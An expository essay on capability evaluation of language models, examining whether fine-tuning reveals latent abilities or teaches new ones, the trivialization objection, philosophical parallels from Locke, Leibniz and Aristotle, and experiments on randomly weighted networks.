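# When Does Fine-Tuning Reveal a Capability? The Trivialization Objection and the Proposed Cutoffs

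## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the idea of a hidden capability

Capability evaluation is the practice of finding out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Developers, governments and independent researchers do it, often to learn whether a model could help someone write convincing phishing emails or design a toxic molecule. The simplest method is to give the model the task in words (a prompt) and check the reply. But models often fail for reasons that have little to do with ability, so evaluators also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the task. They then count what the tuned model achieves as a capability of the original.

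The practice assumes that fine-tuning can elicit a latent capability, one that the model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. But fine-tuning can also teach the model a capability it did not have, since training is how models get their abilities in the first place. Critics can argue that if any amount of fine-tuning counts as elicitation, every large enough network has every capability. To answer this objection, researchers have looked for a cutoff, a limit on fine-tuning beyond which the result no longer counts as evidence of what the original model could do. Proposed cutoffs limit such things as the number of training examples, the computing power used or the information the trainer supplies.

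### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Olmo 3 7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has about 7 billion of them. The network's architecture fixes the order of the steps and where the weights enter them. The input is a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a score for every token in the vocabulary. To generate text, software turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the calculation again.

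Before any training, a program fills the weights with random numbers. This is random initialization, and a network in that state predicts nothing useful. Training then changes the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit a body of text. For N tokens x₁ to x_N, the usual loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that in fact came next. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69. A model that spreads its bets evenly over 100,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.5. At each step the training program works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss on a batch of text, and moves the weight slightly that way.

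Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pre-training run of 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages and most of the rest from academic documents and computer code. Two much shorter stages followed for the 7-billion-weight model: 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on a mixture rich in mathematics and coding problems, and 50 billion tokens to help it handle long documents. Developers call the result a base model. It continues text but has not yet been trained specifically to be a helpful assistant.

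Fine-tuning starts from existing weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies examples of the desired output, such as worked solutions, and lowers the same kind of loss on them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Either method can change every weight, or it can use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a grid of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, the smallest LoRA add-on has one number per row and one per column, 8,192 in all. Multiplying each row's number by each column's number gives a correction for every weight in the grid.

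A network with billions of weights can memorize the answers in its training data. Evaluators therefore report a held-out test score, the share of problems solved in a set not used in training.

### What GSM8K asks and how evaluators score it

GSM8K is a standard test of simple mathematical reasoning, made up of more than 8,500 word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at OpenAI by paying people to write the problems and solutions, and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). About 7,500 of the problems are for training and 1,319 are for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies and divides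 by 16 to get 6 cookies each.

Only the final number counts towards the score. A model gets full marks if it reaches 6 by faulty reasoning, and none if it reasons well but makes a mistake in the last division. The score can also improve while the loss worsens. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-weight model for 100 passes over the training problems, the loss on the test problems soon began to worsen, but the share of them that the model solved on a single try kept rising more or less throughout.

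A model's score on GSM8K can double depending on how the scoring program finds the final answer in the generated text. The solutions in GSM8K end with four hash marks and the answer. A strict program accepts only that format, while a flexible one takes the last number in the text. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models process, the small Microsoft model Phi-3.5-mini gets 37% of GSM8K right under the strict rule and 75% under the flexible one. Tests in *vSkipper* (2026) show how such losses happen. The strict program failed to extract 271 of 1,319 answers from an unmodified model in a chat format, since even a dollar sign between the hash marks and the number voids an answer. The flexible program extracted the wrong number from a modified version of that model, taking 95 instead of 594 because the model had added "Confidence: 95%" after its answer.

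Automatic scoring can understate the performance of strong models too. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), human annotators read the GSM8K answers of Claude 3 Opus, then among the best models available, and found 95.5% of them correct, compared with 80.2% under automatic scoring. In a few cases in that paper, the scoring program had rejected "24.0" because the answer key listed 24.

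### Why a failed prompt settles little

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what shows on a particular occasion. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin illustrate it with a man named Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin will make mistakes in a badly lit room or when he is distracted, but these mistakes do not entail that he lacks the ability.

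Performance can also overstate ability. If Kevin has memorized the labels of the vases on the table, a perfect score shows that he can recognize those vases, but not that he can recognize new ones. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes by cheating with one who knows the material but fails from anxiety, and complains that work on language models almost always looks for the first kind of case and seldom for the second.

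A language model can fail at a task it is able to do because of the wording of the prompt, the number of examples in it or the way software picks the next token. Models also do much better when they can write out their working. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-weight model solved 20.6% of math word problems when fine-tuned to give full solutions, but only 5.2% when fine-tuned to give just the answer. Because a base model is trained to continue text, it may follow a word problem with another word problem, as a textbook would, instead of solving it. Developers also often use reinforcement learning from human preferences to make a model refuse harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model attempts the task, not how well it does when it tries. As evidence, they point out that a little further fine-tuning easily undoes the refusals.

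One could try to assess competence without relying on the model's reply. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if language models have a competence, the natural place to look for it is in the probabilities they assign to sentences, with prompted behaviour as the performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but may still assign suitable probabilities to the alternative endings. This method works well for choosing between two short completions but less well for an eight-step problem, where a model might assign high probability to each line of someone else's correct solution and still be unable to find that solution itself.

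Evaluators therefore fine-tune, and a hypothetical case shows what they hope to learn. Suppose two models each score 0 out of 100 on GSM8K problems under the strict rule. Asked about Beth's cookies, one writes that 96 cookies among 16 people makes 6 each, but omits the hash marks. The other includes the hash marks but gives the wrong answer, 48. The evaluator then tunes both models on 20 solved problems that use the required answer format. The model that was already doing the sums rises to 80, while the one that was guessing reaches only 2, because 20 examples can show where the answer goes but are far too few to teach arithmetic.

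Here a person could have told the two models apart by reading their replies, without any tuning. But a base model that rambles, or a model that refuses, may never attempt the problems, so tuning is needed to find out whether it can solve them. If the evaluator tuned the guessing model on 300,000 solved problems instead of 20, and it also reached 80, it would have scored 0 before tuning and 80 after, exactly like the model that only needed to learn a format. The two scores therefore can't show whether tuning elicited a capability the model already had or taught it a new one.

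### Crediting the original model

Harding and Sharadin's own account of capability is conditional. Roughly, a model can do a task if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that it is doing the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing for this by changing the input. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

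On this account, an evaluator may search freely for a good prompt, since a prompt is part of the conditions, like the light in Kevin's room. Fine-tuning is different because Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so changing the weights produces a different model. They see only a difference of degree between tuning an existing model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. They still allow that tuning can be indirect evidence, because a model that needs very little further computing to succeed, relative to its original training, probably had the ability already. That position is sensible, but it depends on what counts as "very little", and they do not put a number on it.

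Olmo 3 7B and GSM8K make a good test case because the Allen Institute published the model's training data and intermediate weights along with the finished model. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) used them to examine the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training and that later training mainly selects a style or format. They took the version of Olmo 3 7B from the end of pre-training and tuned it in several ways on MetaMath, a set of 395,000 examples that extends the GSM8K training problems. They also tuned a network with the same architecture but random weights, and gave both models the same test with the same minimal prompts.

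It matters which version of Olmo 3 7B counts as the original. Ettinger and colleagues included 152 billion tokens from web pages about mathematics in the pre-training mixture, but saved structured exercises, such as question-and-answer pairs, for midtraining. The model's average over three mathematics tests, including GSM8K, rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during midtraining. The base model that the institute released solves 75.5% of GSM8K when the prompt contains eight worked examples. The three pre-trained models in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study, including Olmo 3 7B, scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before tuning. Some of that gap comes from the prompts and some from midtraining, so not all of it reflects hidden ability in the pre-trained network.

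After tuning on the same exercises, the best scores Vergara-Browne and colleagues reached were 67.6% for the pre-trained network and 1.1% for its untrained counterpart. The mathematics may have been in the pre-trained weights all along, but the gap alone doesn't show this. Olmo 3 7B, the pre-trained network, also began with random weights, and training made it able to do arithmetic. The 1.1% comes from one set of tuning runs, and a longer or better run might have done more with random weights. An evaluator who wants to credit the pre-trained network with 67.6%, and to deny the untrained one the same credit however long someone trains it, needs a rule for when a tuning run's result is evidence about the model as it was before tuning.

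## The argument that every large network would have every capability

Suppose an evaluator has no such rule and counts any amount of tuning. The trivialization objection then runs as follows:

1. A model has a capability if some amount of fine-tuning would bring it to the target performance, the score that counts as success at the task.
2. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from a network's existing weights.
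3. For any learnable task, some amount of training would bring any large enough network to the target performance, whatever weights it starts from.
4. So every large enough network, including one with random weights, has the capability for every learnable task.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it would make capability evaluation pointless. A regulator who asked whether a new model could help someone design a toxic molecule would get a "yes", but would get the same answer about a large network with random weights.

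Few people would assert premise 1 outright, but some common ways of talking come close to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, lists the problem of predicting which capabilities prompting or fine-tuning could "elicit" even though they "may not be present" in the model. If fine-tuning can elicit capabilities that are not present, it is hard to see which ones it could not elicit. Harding and Sharadin (2024) suggest that most practitioners use a loose definition, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt. If fine-tuning counts as another background condition, premise 1 follows.

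Premise 3 also needs the words "learnable" and "large enough". A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. There are more ways than that to fill in a table of 113 billion yes-or-no answers, so some of those tables can't be produced by any network of that size. The objection therefore covers only the tasks that a network of a given size can learn, which include everything that any model of that size has ever learned to do.

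For Olmo 3 7B and grade-school mathematics, premise 3 needs little argument. The model started from random weights, and training took it to 67.6% on GSM8K. Training would very probably have worked as well from a different set of random weights. If all of that training counts as "fine-tuning", the untrained counterpart has the capability too. Anyone who objects that 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training is far too much to count has begun to set a cutoff.

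### What universal approximation theorems prove

The universal approximation theorems, a family of mathematical results often summed up as "neural networks can do anything", are too weak to establish premise 3.

Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, begins with a simple case. Take a function g of a single number x between 0 and 1, and suppose that its slope is never steeper than M. Choose an error ε that you are willing to tolerate. Then a network with one hidden layer of N units, where N is M/ε rounded up, can match g to within ε everywhere. Each unit is a switch that outputs 1 once x reaches the unit's threshold bᵢ = iε/M, and 0 below it. The network adds up the switches with weights aᵢ:

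f(x) = Σ aᵢ · 1(x ≥ bᵢ), where a₀ = g(0) and aᵢ = g(bᵢ) − g(bᵢ₋₁).

The result is a staircase that matches g at every threshold. Between one threshold and the next, x moves by less than ε/M, so g differs from the staircase by at most M × ε/M, which is ε. Fifty switches are enough if the slope never exceeds 5 and the tolerated error is 0.1.

Every weight in this proof comes from g, so whoever builds the network must already know the right answer at all 50 thresholds. Nothing in the procedure resembles learning. More general theorems cover functions of many inputs and almost every kind of unit, but they also show only that suitable weights exist for some large enough network.

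The network needed can be enormous. For a function of d inputs, one construction in Sutherland's notes divides the input space into boxes with sides of length δ and needs roughly 1/δᵈ units. With δ at 0.1, that is 10 units for one input, 10 billion for ten inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Sutherland points out that no proof can avoid this growth if the network has to handle arbitrary continuous functions. But useful tasks are seldom arbitrary. If a computer can work out a function of binary inputs in at most T steps, a network whose size grows only with the square of T can compute it too, so a task that a program can do in few steps does not need an astronomically large network.

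The approximation theorems do not establish whether training would find the weights. *Approximation Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of these theorems, leaves out the question of how to train a network that generalizes, and a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture likewise treats approximation as one of three parts of the problem. Hutter writes in *Universality of Neural Networks* that being able to represent a function, at least approximately, is necessary for learning it.

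One obstacle is that training moves the weights in small steps and can get stuck. Finding the best weights is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. According to Sutherland, this is true even of a single unit of a common type with a squared-error loss. This result concerns the worst cases, and training succeeds on many ordinary tasks. But the existence of good weights does not in general imply that training will find them.

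The other obstacle is that training data are finite. A family of functions rich enough to approximate everything can also fit any labels, including wrong ones, on any finite set of examples. Some function in such a family answers all 7,500 GSM8K training problems correctly and all 1,319 test problems incorrectly. For the same reason, no fixed number of examples can guarantee a low error, with high probability, for every possible source of data. Sutherland adds that "decision trees can do anything" is just as true. A decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions about the input, and people don't conclude from its flexibility that every decision tree has the capability to do arithmetic.

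Premise 3 therefore has to rest on what training has actually achieved. Experiments on networks with random weights bear on how widely the premise holds, but the objection needs only a modest version of it. If an untrained network could learn whatever a trained network with the same architecture has learned, then unlimited fine-tuning cannot distinguish the two.

### Trying, succeeding and never trying

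Harding and Sharadin reject the loose definition of capability for a reason unrelated to fine-tuning. A chat model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will give the correct answer when asked for the sum of 23 and 34, and a similar prompt would produce the correct answer to any other sum, but the model has not added anything. Their conditional analysis, on which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds whenever it tries, excludes such cases because the model was not trying to add. The analysis adapts a proposal about human abilities, which they trace to the philosopher G. E. Moore in 1910, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried.

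The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions and uses a test chosen in advance to discard every output that does not count as an attempt. The evaluator then uses the success rate among the remaining outputs to decide whether the model has the capability. On the problem about Beth's cookies, the evaluator would discard a refusal or a reply that only poses another word problem, but would keep the answer 48 and count it as a failure.

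Read literally, this analysis would give an untrained network every capability without any tuning. If a network never attempts the problems, the evaluator discards all of its outputs, and "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is true because there are no counterexamples. Yet an untrained network behaves much like UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random with equal chances, and they hold that very few ability claims are true of UNIFORM.

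Harding and Sharadin discuss a similar case, a model trained so thoroughly to refuse that it would never try to produce hate speech under any prompt. They suggest a possible amendment from the philosophy of action, which is that the model must also have some action "practically available" that would lead to success. Availability depends on how much probability the model assigns to the texts that would carry out the action. An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens assigns every token about the same probability, so any particular 50-token solution has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵⁰. Even a great many alternative wordings would not make an attempt likely. The amendment therefore excludes the untrained network, but also the model that always refuses. Harding and Sharadin are inclined to accept this and say that training has removed the refusing model's ability. An evaluator who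 knows that a little further tuning could restore the ability will be less comfortable saying so.

Harding and Sharadin discuss fine-tuning itself in one paragraph and a footnote, where they in effect accept premise 2 and reject premise 1. They see no difference in kind between tuning and training, but they consider the tuned model a different model, whose success is at most indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that limited tuning could be a practical substitute for a long search through prompts. They also propose that the computing budget needed might be a natural measure of how hard a capability is to elicit, and leave this idea for others to explore.

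### Fine-tuning as evidence

An evaluator can reject premise 1, and reject the idea that having a capability consists in being tunable, but still treat a tuned model's success as evidence of what the original could do. Similarly, a doctor can treat a fever as evidence of an infection without believing that the infection consists of the fever. This position seems at first to escape the objection entirely, since it removes the argument's opening premise.

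It does not escape completely. How strongly a success supports the claim that the original model had the capability depends on how often models without it would have succeeded too. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(success | had it) / P(success | lacked it).

Suppose a batch of models all fail at arithmetic when prompted, but half have a hidden ability to do it. After tuning on 20 examples, 90% of the models with the ability reach the target performance, as do 2% of those without it. Success is therefore 45 times as likely in a model with the ability, and it raises the probability of hidden ability from 50% to about 98%. After tuning on 300,000 examples, the figures are 99% and 95%, so a success raises the probability only to about 51%. With unlimited training, both figures would be 100% under premise 3, and a success would be no evidence of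 hidden ability.

So the objection applies to fine-tuning as evidence only when the tuning is unlimited. This is much less damaging, and it turns a puzzle about what capabilities are into one that experiments can address, which is how often models that lack a capability reach the target under a given amount of tuning.

The untrained counterpart gives a first estimate of that rate, but the estimate is probably too low, because a network with random weights has to learn English before it can understand the problem about Beth and her cookies. A model trained only on novels that contain no arithmetic would also lack the capability, but it would already know English. The tuned Olmo 3 7B scored 67.6% and its untrained counterpart 1.1%, which makes it unlikely that every network would have done as well with the same tuning. The gap is only weak evidence about whether a model that could read but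 not calculate would have done as well.

Evaluators also can't easily tell which models lack the capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), which proposes a way to measure what a model absorbs from its tuning data, points out that accuracy, loss curves and the number of examples needed do not cleanly separate a latent capability from an absent one. Evaluators need some models whose hidden abilities they know about in another way, for example because they put them there.

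Anyone who treats fine-tuning results as evidence of a "latent capability" must also say what that capability is. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, it is the existence of some prompt under which the original weights would do the task. Others might look for a mechanism inside the network that carries out the calculation. Someone who accepts neither account, and means only that the model is easy to train, has returned to premise 1 with an unstated limit on the tuning.

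### Locke, Leibniz and Aristotle

Philosophers argued about the same problem in the seventeenth century, in their debate over whether people are born with knowledge. In *An Essay concerning Human Understanding* (1689), Locke attacked the view that certain principles are imprinted on the mind from birth. Its defenders had to explain why children show no sign of knowing these principles. One explanation was that a truth can be in the mind before the person thinks of it, because the mind is capable of knowing it.

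Locke replied that if the mere capacity to know a truth makes it innate, then every truth that anyone learns is innate, and so is every truth that a person could have learned but never did. The mathematician's basic maxims would be no more innate than the theorems derived from them. The doctrine would be only "a very improper way of speaking", since nobody had denied that minds can learn. Locke himself thought that the capacity is innate and the knowledge acquired. The trivialization objection is very nearly the same argument, with "network" in place of "mind" and "latent" in place of "innate".

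Leibniz replied to Locke in a dialogue, *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which Jonathan Bennett put into modern English in 2005. One character presents Locke's case and another, Theophilus, speaks for Leibniz. Theophilus accepts part of the objection's conclusion. He says that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, because a person could work it out with closed eyes from what is already in the mind. He does not extend this to facts that people can learn only through the senses.

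Theophilus then denies that the innate knowledge he means is a bare capacity. Wax can take any shape and an empty page can take any words, but a block of marble might have veins that outline a figure of Hercules. A sculptor would still have to uncover the figure, yet the block would be more disposed to become Hercules than anything else, and in that sense Hercules would already be in it. Leibniz believed that the mind contains necessary truths in this way, as dispositions.

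Leibniz allows that exposing the veins in the marble could take a lot of work. If he is right, the amount of labour is a poor guide to what the block contained, and what matters is how much of the shape came from the stone rather than the sculptor. An evaluator can likewise do a lot of work on a network while giving it very little guidance, for example by running thousands of training steps on a handful of examples. Conversely, overwriting a random network's weights with those of a tuned Olmo 3 7B takes almost no computing. The resulting network would score 67.6% on GSM8K, but none of that score would be due to the random weights. Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that success with little effort is evidence of a capability needs some restriction to exclude this case.

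Aristotle, in *On the Soul*, had separated two kinds of potential about two thousand years before Locke. We may call someone a knower because humans can learn, or because that person has learned grammar and can use it at will when nothing external interferes. Both are only potential knowers compared with someone who is using the knowledge now. To become an actual knower, the first has to change through instruction, while the second only has to start using what they have learned. Aristotle says that we should not call what brings about this second transition "teaching". He compares the two kinds of potential to the different senses in which we say that a boy or an adult could become a general. Later in the work, he repeats that the potential that remains after learning differs from the potential before it.

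In these terms, the untrained counterpart is the boy, and a model with a latent capability is the grammarian who happens to be silent. Premise 1 treats the two alike. Aristotle's criterion for the grammarian is that he can use his knowledge at will when nothing external interferes, which suits people better than networks. The criterion fits prompting quite well, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, much as building a house does not alter the builder in Aristotle's example. Fine-tuning changes the weights both when it removes an obstacle, such as a habit of refusal, and when it supplies the skill itself. An evaluator wants to know which of these happened in a tuned model, and Aristotle's distinction provides no way to find out.

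### Four ways to respond

One response is to accept the conclusion, as Leibniz did for arithmetic. Every large enough network then has every learnable capability, and evaluators stop asking which models have which capabilities. This position is consistent, but people will still want to know why one network needs 20 examples to solve word problems and another needs trillions of tokens of text, and the word "capability" would no longer help explain the difference.

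Another option is to side with Locke and count only what a model does with its weights unchanged as evidence of its capabilities. Evaluators who did this would often miss abilities that a refusal or an unfamiliar answer format conceals, including dangerous ones that a user could bring out with an afternoon of training. They would also still face the trivialization problem, because a model can also learn from its prompt. For example, a model that can only copy will answer Beth's problem correctly if the prompt contains the full solution. To exclude such prompts, Harding and Sharadin rely on their condition about trying. But when a long prompt is full of worked examples, it is not obvious whether the model is being reminded of the task or learning how to do it.

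A third possibility is to treat having a capability as a matter of degree. The evaluator reports the least tuning that brings a model to the target performance, without setting a cutoff. A model that needs 20 examples then has more of the capability than one that needs 300,000, and the untrained network has hardly any. This keeps all the information from the test, and it fits Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that the computing budget could measure how hard a capability is to elicit. But the ranking depends on how the evaluator measures tuning. One model might need few examples and many passes over them, while another needs many examples and a single pass. The first looks more capable if the evaluator counts examples, but the second may look more capable if the evaluator counts computation. A developer deciding whether to release a model also eventually needs a yes-or-no answer.

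The remaining response is to amend premise 1 so that only tuning within a cutoff counts. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) includes such a cutoff in its definition of when a pre-trained model's capability is relevant to a task. The capability is relevant if fine-tuning can turn it into a correct solution with a dataset much smaller than the one used for pre-training. It is strongly relevant if the solution works across the whole range of tuning data, and weakly relevant if the solution works only on part of that range, for instance because the model has learned to exploit an accidental feature of the examples. The definition does not specify how much smaller the dataset must be. This vagueness did not matter for the paper's purposes, but it would matter to an evaluator who has to decide whether a model has a capability.

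A cutoff is similar to a measurement of degree because both require a quantity to measure. The cutoff adds a value beyond which a fine-tuning result no longer counts as revealing a capability. People can always dispute the exact value, and the right one depends on how the evaluator will use the verdict. Choosing the quantity is harder, but the requirements for a good one can be stated in advance.

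### Three checks for a cutoff

Any cutoff should exclude the network's untrained counterpart. If tuning within the limit brings a network with random weights to the target performance, the same result from a trained model is no evidence that its pre-training produced the capability. A rule that the tuning data must be much smaller than the pre-training data excludes the untrained network only because that network had no pre-training data. If the same network were pre-trained on trillions of tokens of random characters, the rule would allow a large tuning dataset, although the network would still know no English or arithmetic. To be convincing, a cutoff should exclude the untrained network because of how it responds to tuning, and should also exclude networks that, like this one, learned nothing useful from extensive training.

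A cutoff should also include clear cases of hidden ability. One is the model that worked out that each guest gets 6 cookies but lost the mark because it left out the hash marks. Another is a model that solved word problems until its developer trained it to refuse them, provided that the refusal training left the rest of its behaviour intact. This check stops evaluators from satisfying the previous one by setting an absurdly strict limit. A limit of zero examples excludes every untrained network, but it also excludes both of these models, so it is equivalent to Locke's position. For the check to work, evaluators need to be sure of the hidden ability on grounds other than the tuning result they are trying to interpret.

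The last requirement is that irrelevant changes should not move the verdict. The plainest examples are changes to the weights that leave every output of the network exactly as it was. Take a unit that multiplies its input x by a weight w, replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the rest on through a second weight a. For any input,

a · max(0, wx) = (a/10) · max(0, 10wx).

Making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller therefore changes nothing a user could observe. If a cutoff on how far the weights may move includes a tuned behaviour for one version of the network but excludes the same behaviour for the other, then the result depends on an arbitrary choice about how to write the network down.

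Other irrelevant changes affect how the training is recorded, not the network. Splitting one document of ten solved problems into ten documents multiplies the number of examples by ten without adding any mathematics. Shuffling the examples should not matter much either, and if it turns a pass into a fail, the result reflects that training run more than the model. Changes of training method are harder to classify, since switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA, or from one learning rate to another, can alter how many examples a model needs. An evaluator could call the difference irrelevant and report the best result from several methods, or could fix one method and state it as part of the cutoff. An evaluator who reports the best result should run the same search for the untrained counterpart.

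## What networks with random weights can be made to do

The objection's third premise is that some amount of training would bring any large enough network to the target performance on any learnable task, even from random weights. Researchers have tried this by training every weight, and also by keeping the random weights fixed and adjusting something else, such as which weights the network uses or what appears next to the input. How far each result supports the objection depends on how much the researchers could adjust and whether the network then succeeded on new inputs.

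### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers from random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one version, they replaced every training label with a random class. A network with about 1.6 million weights still learned the assigned labels for 100% of the training images, but it classified only 9.8% of new images correctly, no better than guessing. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and classified 86% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

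Zhang and colleagues did not change the training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labels for n inputs of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, that comes to 103,072 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in their network.

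The untrained counterpart of Olmo 3 7B could very probably memorize the answers to all 7,500 GSM8K training problems. If giving the right answers to training questions counted as a capability, the objection would therefore succeed easily. Using held-out test scores instead rules out this version of the objection.

The random labels also help explain the 86%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper on why networks generalize, explains that if these networks could represent only simple rules, they would have failed on random labels during training. They succeeded, so the architecture alone does not confine a network to rules that carry over to new images. The two runs differed only in their labels, so the network's success on new images depended on what it learned from the true labels.

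### Choosing which weights to keep

A random network can also be turned into a working classifier without changing any weight. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave every weight a score. The network used only the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer and treated the others as zero. After each batch of labelled images, the training program adjusted the scores to reduce the loss, which changed the selection of weights.

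This method selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random network. The selected subnetwork classified 73.3% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, the same as a conventionally trained network with 21.8 million weights. Training all 69 million weights conventionally gives 78.1%. The best version of the method started with weights that had the same size within each layer and random signs. Drawing the weights from a bell curve instead lowered accuracy to 68.0%.

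It is tempting to conclude that the classifier was in the random network all along. It was there in the sense in which every statue is in a plain block of marble, and Leibniz's argument needed a block with veins. A count of the possible selections shows how much the sculptor contributed. A network with four weights has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible masks, as researchers call a list of which weights to keep, so it takes four yes-or-no answers, or 4 bits, to specify one. A network with n weights has 2ⁿ masks, which takes n bits. If the mask must keep a fixed share k of the weights, the number is slightly lower:

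bits ≈ n × [−k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k)].

With k at 0.3 the bracket is 0.88, so a mask for 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits. A label from 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, so a million labels take about 10 million. The mask could therefore encode every training label six times. The search may have needed fewer bits, since many masks might work equally well. If one mask in a thousand did, 10 bits would be enough to pick one out. But Ramanujan and colleagues made 100 passes over the training images to find theirs, and when they kept all the weights, the network's outputs were random.

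Selecting weights is a form of training, even though no weight changes. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) describes a single untrained network that handles thousands of tasks, with a separate mask for each. Because the weights are the same throughout, whatever fits the network to a particular task must be in the mask. *No Free Prune* (2024) gives a formal version of this point, in which a mask derived from data adds to the network's effective number of parameters.

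Strong lottery ticket theorems show that random networks contain good subnetworks. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proved the first. For any target network with l layers and bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with 2l layers contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within a chosen error of the target's on every input of bounded size.

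The proof works by finding a close match for each target weight among a surplus of random ones. Suppose the target weight is 0.37, an error of 0.01 is acceptable, and the random weights are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each random weight then has a 1% chance of being close enough, so the chance of finding at least one match among 500 is 99%. The actual proof matches products of two weights, which is why the random network needs twice as many layers as the target. Later proofs cut the required surplus to logarithmic order, according to *LotteryCodec* (2025), a paper on image compression. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) extends the theory to attention, the part of a language model that draws on earlier tokens.

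These theorems give the objection less support than they seem to. Anyone who uses the proof to build a subnetwork must already have the target network's weights, which for grade-school mathematics means having a trained model such as Olmo 3 7B. The theorems also require the random network to be larger than the target, so they do not show that Olmo's untrained counterpart, which is the same size, contains a copy of it. Without a target to copy, one has to search for a subnetwork, and Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the best one for every source of data. Searches often work in practice, but they take a lot of computation. The improved method in *Double-Scoring* (2026) uses essentially as much as ordinary training.

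Masks can also produce some ability with language. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) applied different masks to the same random weights to make the successive layers of a translation model. On two translation tests, the model's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, were 29.5 and 17.3. When they added word representations from a pre-trained model, the scores rose to 34.1 and 25.2, or 98% and 92% of what fully trained models achieved. Almost a third of the higher score on the second test therefore depended on knowledge of words from pre-training.

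### Training only the embeddings

Olmo 3 7B, like most current language models, is a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, passes the lists through its layers, and converts the last list into scores for the next token. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left all the layers at their random values and trained only the embeddings for tokens and positions and the final conversion into scores.

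With two layers and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, these networks scored 100% on test examples of four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding pairs of ten-digit numbers, looking up a value that had followed a given marker earlier in the input, and judging whether a string of up to 60 parentheses was balanced. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far too many for the embeddings to store every sum, so the random layers must have done part of the calculation.

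Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers before any training, and that the embeddings only supply a suitable encoding. Their results are the best evidence for the literal form of the objection's conclusion, but supplying that encoding takes more training than "only" suggests. Even the parentheses task, which has a vocabulary of four symbols, required training roughly 70,000 numbers, most of them for positions. The networks also had to be wide. With embeddings of 16 numbers, a random network with trained embeddings reached 1.3% accuracy on modular addition, while a fully trained network of the same width reached 97.2%. A wide random network performs many different calculations, and training the embeddings picks out useful ones, much as a mask does.

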